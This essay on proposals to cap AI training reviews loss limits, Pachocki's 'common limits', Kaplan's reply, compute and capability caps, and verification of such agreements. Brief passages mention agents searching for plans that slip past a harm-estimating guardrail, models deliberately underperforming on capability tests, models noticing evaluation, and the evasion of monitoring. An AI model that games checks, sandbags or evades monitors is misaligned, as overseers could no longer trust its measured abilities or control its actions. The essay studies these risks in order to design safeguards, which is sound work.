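Repeated training can exceed a limit even when each round stays within it. Suppose a developer trains a model to imitate the best 1% of its own answers, then does the same with the new model. Each round can make a rare bad answer 100 times as likely, so after three rounds a one-in-a-million answer could become the usual one. The developer can prevent this by measuring every round against the original model. If the limit is a total increase of 100 times, the second and third rounds can use only what the first left over. This works only as long as the developer keeps to the limit, which may be difficult if competitors don't.

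### Objectives with a correct answer

Another approach keeps the continuous loss but changes its target. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a *Scientist AI*, which would help people understand the world without pursuing goals in it. Its training would reward correct answers, including correct probabilities where the evidence is incomplete.

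As with the next-token loss, a system would get the best score by giving the true probabilities. If the evidence supports a claim with a probability of 70%, answering 80% makes the average loss worse. More optimisation therefore brings the answer closer to the right one, without the incentive to overshoot that a flawed reward can create.

The next-token loss trains a model to predict what people write, including their errors and lies, so a perfect predictor of web text would repeat a popular misconception as often as people do. A Scientist AI would need to learn what is true, but most questions that matter don't come with reliable answers to train on. If developers used people's judgements instead, the system would learn to give answers that people find convincing, and the objective would again be a flawed proxy.

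Giving the best possible answer to every question is a fixed target, but also an ambitious one. A system that met it would be enormously capable, and no developer would get anywhere near it, so the loss could keep improving for as long as anyone kept training. Compared with a threshold, this kind of objective gives developers less reason to stop training, but further training is less likely to corrupt the answers.

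A purely predictive system could also become part of an agent when used. A short program could repeatedly query it for the action most likely to achieve some goal and then carry out that action.

Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the system as a guardrail for AI agents that other people build. For example, it could estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause serious harm and block the action if the estimate exceeds one in ten thousand. This would bring back a threshold, but people would set it and it would apply when the system is in use. If an agent searched through thousands of plans for one that passes, it would tend to find plans whose danger the guardrail underestimates. Stronger agents would require more accurate estimates, so developers would have to keep lowering the guardrail's loss as agents improved.

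## Could developers afford to stop at a fixed level?

A developer could train a model to a fixed level and from then on only sell it and make it cheaper to run. This would save a lot of money at first, since Anthropic, for example, spends most of its compute budget on research and development rather than on serving customers. But customers could soon buy an equally capable model elsewhere for less.

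### The price of standing still

Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50. The fastest falls were the most recent, so they may not have lasted. But even at the slowest rate, work that costs a customer $1,000 today would cost about $111 in a year and $12 in two. A developer whose model never improved would have to sell nine times as much work each year as the year before to keep its revenue level.

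The costs of a developer that stopped at a fixed level would fall too, because newer chips and better software make any model cheaper to run. But some of the fall in price comes from new, smaller models that match older, larger ones. To benefit from that, the developer would have to keep training new models at the old level.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, limit how long it could charge a premium. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best of them trailed the frontier by about three months on average, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). With a similar lag, a developer that stopped at the frontier today would have a free equivalent to compete with by spring. Any company with enough chips could then sell the same ability, and the price would tend towards the cost of running the model. (Reputation, support and existing contracts would slow this down.)

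If a developer stopped at a fixed level, rivals that kept improving their models would pull ahead. Ivanov cites a frontier trend of 16.6 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so after one year the rivals' lead would be most of the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

### Do customers settle for adequate models?

Some developers do stop at a fixed level. The Deep View, an AI newsletter, reports that companies are turning to small models, with millions to a few billion parameters, to cut costs and handle narrow tasks, where these models may outperform much larger ones. Investors have valued Mistral AI, Liquid AI and Sakana, which work on lightweight and niche models, at over $1 billion each. These valuations are weak evidence of what customers spend, though, and the sums are small by frontier standards. Sakana's latest funding round raised $135 million, about what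 Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure every 30 hours in the third quarter of 2026.

Older evidence suggests that most business customers move to newer models quickly. In July 2025, Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in Anthropic, reported that 45% of Anthropic's users were using Claude 4 Sonnet within a month of its release, while the share using Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 83% to 16%. Open-weight models handled 13% of the work that businesses gave to AI, down from 19% six months earlier.

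These customers considered price as well as quality. Claude 4 Sonnet cost the same as its predecessor, and Anthropic sold a stronger model, Claude 4 Opus, at five times the price. So the figures show that an old model loses customers to a better one at the same price, as would happen to a developer that stopped improving its models. They don't show whether that developer could keep its customers by cutting its price far enough.

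How much a customer will pay for extra ability depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose one model fails at a task 4% of the time and a stronger one 2%. If the task is writing software and each mistake costs $50 to repair, the stronger model saves an average of $1 per task, so a price difference of a few cents per task hardly matters. If the task is sorting emails and a mistake costs one cent, the stronger model saves only a fiftieth of a cent per task, and the customer should buy the cheaper one.

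Even the market for cheap models depends partly on someone continuing to train large ones, because developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, a method called *distillation*. Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all offer small models. A company could probably make a living from cheap, adequate models for simple, high-volume work. But its business would probably be much smaller, and could hardly pay for $800 billion of chip contracts like those Anthropic has signed.

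### Fixed quality and the NanoGPT speedrun

A developer that fixed the quality of its model would still have to compete on something, most obviously cost. Cost per task is also a continuous metric, and a lower cost is always better.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that the researcher Keller Jordan started in 2024, uses a fixed target. Contestants train a small language model until its loss on held-out web text reaches 3.28, and the fastest run holds the record. They get no extra credit for a lower loss. The target comes from Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2 Small, which took 45 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips.

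The rules fix the hardware and the stream of training and validation tokens, but contestants may change nearly everything else, including the network, the optimiser and the batch size. Because the final loss varies by chance between runs, they must repeat the run enough times to show, at a significance level of 1%, that the average loss is no higher than 3.28.

| Date | Record | Main change |
|---|---|---|
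| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Karpathy's version |
| June 2024 | 31.4 minutes | Better learning rate and position encoding |
| Early October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | A new optimiser, Muon |
| Mid-November 2024 | 5.0 minutes | Faster attention over longer stretches of text |
| January 2025 | 3.0 minutes | Several changes to attention and the optimiser |

That is a fifteenfold improvement in about eight months, and contestants have cut the time further since. The improvement came partly from learning more per token, as the later runs needed well under a billion tokens instead of 10 billion. Engineering also helped, and one record fell mainly because of an upgrade to the software library PyTorch.

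Methods developed to reach a fixed loss faster are also useful in other training runs. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI, for example, used a version of the Muon optimizer to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. A method that reaches a loss of 3.28 faster will usually reach a lower loss in the time the old method took, so developers who don't accept the target can use the time saved to go past it. Lower running costs also let developers do more with a fixed level of ability. If running a model becomes ten times cheaper, the same budget pays for ten times as many copies.

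### Pachocki's common limits

A developer that stops alone loses customers to its rivals, but if the leading developers all stopped at the same level, none would fall behind. Pachocki proposed a version of this in November 2026, along with OpenAI's loss figures. The LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage. Developers would commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The standard would set a first limit and specify what developers must achieve before going beyond it, and further limits would follow.

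The proposal concerns models whose loss on OpenAI's code is between 0.70 and 0.68, the range where the typical probability of the correct token passes one half. Pachocki expects models in this range to have new abilities that developers may not yet be testing for. He also expects existing methods of checking a model's behaviour to work less well, and models to become more aware that someone is evaluating or training them. By the time such models are first used, he wants shared norms for evaluating them and for attacking developers' *safety cases* (structured arguments that a system is safe).

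A limit on pretraining loss would apply whether people or AI systems found the training methods, because the loss measures the result. Developers can also forecast the loss before a run and track it during one, so staff would know in advance whether they were about to cross the limit. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Cotra calling perplexity a natural metric to create limits around.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four difficulties that Pachocki himself named:

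- **Comparison between developers.** Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. A single limit per token would therefore stop Anthropic earlier. OpenAI staff replied that it would be easy to adjust for this. Bits per byte would remove most of the difference, though not all of it.
- **Distance from evaluations that people can act on.** A loss of 0.69 doesn't tell anyone whether a model can help build a weapon, or what precaution to take.
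- **Progress outside pretraining.** The loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning or longer reasoning.
- **The unknown floor.** If nobody knows how low the loss can go, nobody can say whether a limit leaves most of the possible improvement untouched or hardly any.

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, are most concerned about progress outside pretraining. They think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared test set. The second and fourth difficulties mainly concern when to apply a limit, and they favor applying one now because they think alignment, security and society's preparations are all inadequate.

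### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed the data and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He wants to prevent *recursive self-improvement* (AI systems building better AI systems) from happening without human oversight. He values loss as a research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it to set a limit, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes.

One problem with a limit on loss is that loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. Such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which had a higher loss but was more capable. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's general point that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. A limit needs the upper bound, because it is meant to keep every model with a permitted loss below some level of ability, and o3 might not stay below it.

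Another drawback is that a developer could, with almost no effort, make the reported loss worse without making the model weaker, for example by flattening the model's output probabilities. An auditor could easily detect this by recalibrating the probabilities and measuring the loss again, but subtler changes to the training data might be much harder to undo.

The last drawback is that developers who are not allowed to lower the pretraining loss will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Faisal adds that developers could end up with smaller base models and heavier, possibly less safe, later training.

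Kaplan proposes tracking three other things: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors based at the companies would check the figures. Faisal describes these measures as a replacement for a loss cap, while 凤凰网 describes them as an addition to one.

They would also support a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. After finishing a model that advances the frontier, a developer would wait a set number of days before using it to develop stronger AI. With a 60-day wait, the developer couldn't use a model finished on 1 March to build its successor until 30 April. This would limit how quickly each generation of models contributes to the next without capping their ability.

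Kaplan's objection about incentives is persuasive against a limit on loss alone. But a limit on the finished model's capability would cover gains from both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so developers would have no special reason to favour reinforcement learning.

### Gaming and stored-up progress

Larsen and colleagues analysed a simple version of Pachocki's idea, in which developers don't train any model with a lower loss than today's models for at least the next few months. They think this would be good, though not as good as some other ways of slowing down.

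Supporters of a fixed limit on next-token loss agree that developers could game it, but point out that a concrete number is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case. Auditors would need to read the training code and datasets, and might also need to train the model a little further to bring out abilities that the developer had hidden. Some cases would still be unclear. For example, if a developer switches to multi-token or masked prediction, or adopts an unusual tokenizer, and next-token loss gets worse, it's hard to say whether the developer has evaded the limit or just found a different way to train.

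Their other main worry is an *overhang*, or improvements that developers have found but not used. A loss cap doesn't stop researchers from looking for better methods. Suppose better methods triple training efficiency every year and the cap lasts two years. When it ends, a developer can train as if it had nine times the computation. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, that alone would remove about 28% of the excess loss in one step. Methods can also leak or be stolen, and a rival outside the agreement could then use them immediately.

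Larsen and colleagues point out that almost every way of slowing down creates some overhang. Developers who move chips from research to other uses can move them back, and those who delay releasing models accumulate unreleased capabilities. A cap on loss creates somewhat less overhang than a cap on general capability, because post-training can continue in the meantime.

An overhang is harmful on balance only if the rush afterwards does more harm than the delay did good. If a cap lasted a year and developers then caught up completely in one month, people would have eleven extra months to prepare, but they would then face a year of progress in a month. If developers lifted the cap gradually, there might be no rush.

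The cap could still fail completely. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any person. They think this AI could then probably build stronger systems without crossing the limit. They conclude that the cap would be incomplete but not harmful, unless it displaced better measures, and that people could extend a first standard. Their support depends on a reasonable third party judging compliance, and Pachocki's article doesn't name one. They would favour the proposal much more if it also limited work on better pretraining methods.

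### How much would a loss cap slow progress?

Ivanov tried to measure how fast models improve when the loss of their base models stays the same. His formula for the 19 open-weight models has the form

$$\text{ECI} = a - b \times \text{loss} + c \times \text{release date in years},$$

where $c$ is the improvement per year at a fixed loss. It came out at 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. Over the reasoning era, the best open-weight score rose by 13.3 points a year. Dividing the two gives 52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

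If the same ratio applied under a cap, models would improve about half as fast, so a gain of 20 points would take 2.9 years instead of 1.5. Ivanov thinks halving the rate of progress would be better than doing nothing, and might be the right amount to slow it.

He is unsure, with good reason, whether the result carries over to frontier developers. These models were trained without a cap on loss, and under a cap developers would move people and chips into post-training, so ability at a fixed loss would probably rise faster. The models span just 18 months, and the largest DeepSeek model is missing because it didn't fit on the machine. Restricting the data to one developer can change the estimate noticeably, although 52% stays within the margins of error.

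OpenAI's models gained 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 at almost the same loss. The gain took about 11 months, a rate more than three times Ivanov's, and came from the step to reasoning models, which his sample leaves out. If another step like that is still to come, a loss cap would do little to slow it, but if post-training is running out of large gains, the cap could slow progress by more than half.

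### Capping compute or capability instead

A limit on computing power is attractive because inspectors can count chips and power stations without access to the model. But a limit on each training run gets weaker as methods improve. A cap of $10^{26}$ FLOPs, for example, wouldn't have stopped most of the Claude models released in 2026. Tenobrus, a commentator quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, thinks a limit on loss would be much better than one on compute, because greater efficiency seems to account for much of the recent acceleration.

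A wider limit could cover the chips used for experiments as well as final training runs. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, prefers compute caps to any limit on the ability of finished models. His second choice is a delay before deployment. He argues that research has to slow down too, because otherwise better methods will accumulate until somebody steals them and the slowdown ends. He also thinks nobody knows how to gather strong evidence that it is safe to resume. Davidmanheim agrees that a limit on pretraining alone can't be enough, but considers loss harder to manipulate than most alternatives. He would start by stopping all training until developers agreed on rules.

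A cap on a capability score would also limit gains that don't show up in loss. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the 2024 acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) at about 90%. A cap on the ECI would have applied to that acceleration, most of which a cap on loss would have missed.

However, the index is too imprecise for a legal or contractual limit. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a margin of error from 151.5 to 158.4. That range covers about five months of frontier progress, so a cap at 155 would invite disputes about whether such a model had crossed it. The developer also learns the score only after training the model, and could deliberately make the model underperform on the tests.

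| Limit on | What can still improve | How a developer might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Post-training, reasoning, unused methods | Raise the measured loss without weakening the model |
| Compute per training run | Methods, data, results of many smaller runs | Use a more efficient recipe |
| Capability score | Unused methods, abilities the tests miss | Underperform on the tests |
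| Early use of new models in research | Everything, after a delay | Dispute which models advance the frontier |

A combination of limits would be harder to evade than any single limit. For example, a developer that artificially raised its measured loss would still have to explain a high capability score.

### An economy that aims for enough

All these limits work against the incentives of the companies they cover. A more radical response is to change the incentives, so that firms and governments aim for enough instead of as much as possible.

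Post-growth economists have argued for something like this since the 1970s, mainly for environmental reasons. In *Steady-State Economics* (1977), Herman Daly proposed quotas on natural resource use and upper and lower limits on income. Kate Raworth's *Doughnut Economics* (2017) sets a floor of basic needs for everyone and an environmental ceiling for the economy. Anything between the two is acceptable, much as it is for an agent that aims for a range of results instead of a maximum.

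An AI company that only had to meet a stated need and cover its costs would have little reason to train a stronger model once its current one met that need. Its owner might be a foundation or a public body with no share price to raise. Companies already settle for good enough results to some extent, and Simon thought many firms seek a satisfactory profit rather than the highest possible one.

The standard reply is the economist Milton Friedman's 1953 argument that competition removes firms that don't behave as if they were maximising profit. It fits frontier AI fairly well at present, though it is too strong in general, since a firm with loyal customers can earn less than the maximum for decades. In AI, the price of a fixed level of ability falls so fast that a developer can't rely on income from last year's model for long, and investors who expect growth pay for much of the research. Governments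 compete too, and a country that settled for adequate AI would worry about the military use of better AI elsewhere.

It's also hard to say how capable AI needs to be. A model that sorts emails can be good enough, but people will keep wanting better treatments for cancer. Whoever writes a post-growth rule would have to decide which needs justify stronger AI, and a general-purpose model serves both kinds of need.

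Verification is the other obstacle, for a new economic order as much as for an agreement between a few companies. Suppose a developer would gain $G$ from secretly crossing a limit and lose $P$ if inspectors caught it. With a probability $p$ of getting caught, cheating pays on average unless

$$p > \frac{G}{G + P}.$$

If crossing the limit is worth $10 billion to a developer and the penalty is $2 billion, inspectors need to catch more than 83% of violations to deter it. A $40 billion penalty lowers that threshold to 20%. With a purely voluntary promise, the penalty is mostly damage to the developer's reputation, so detection has to be close to certain.

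Some ways to detect whether developers have stopped at a fixed level are under discussion. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports the share of AI research that AI does, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations, who would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor these metrics. Outside evaluators could then check a company's claims about models it never releases, but only if the company lets them in.

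### What developers have agreed to

The main agreement so far is the White House Accord on "super intelligence", which President Trump and six AI companies signed in late September 2026. It is voluntary and, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits, and names Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories. All four are American, so the accord doesn't bind the Chinese developers of leading open-weight models.

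These commitments concern how companies supervise their own work. None of the reported terms sets a limit on loss, compute or capability scores. Basu (2026) sums them up in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, connects Pachocki's proposal to the accord, in which the companies agreed to establish safety standards and best practices. In a comment that Don't Worry About the Vase reproduces, he argues that discussing perplexity could further those goals. He hopes the field can agree on common limits. But OpenAI staff told Davidmanheim and other critics that the company hadn't made a specific proposal, and it has not published a number that it promises not to exceed.

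Faisal reports that in late November Anthropic, acting alone, delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks because of concerns about self-improvement. At its recent pace, the frontier gains about two ECI points in six weeks. Open Magazine reports that the White House is considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation. That would give the accord's audits legal force but wouldn't by itself add a limit for auditors to check.
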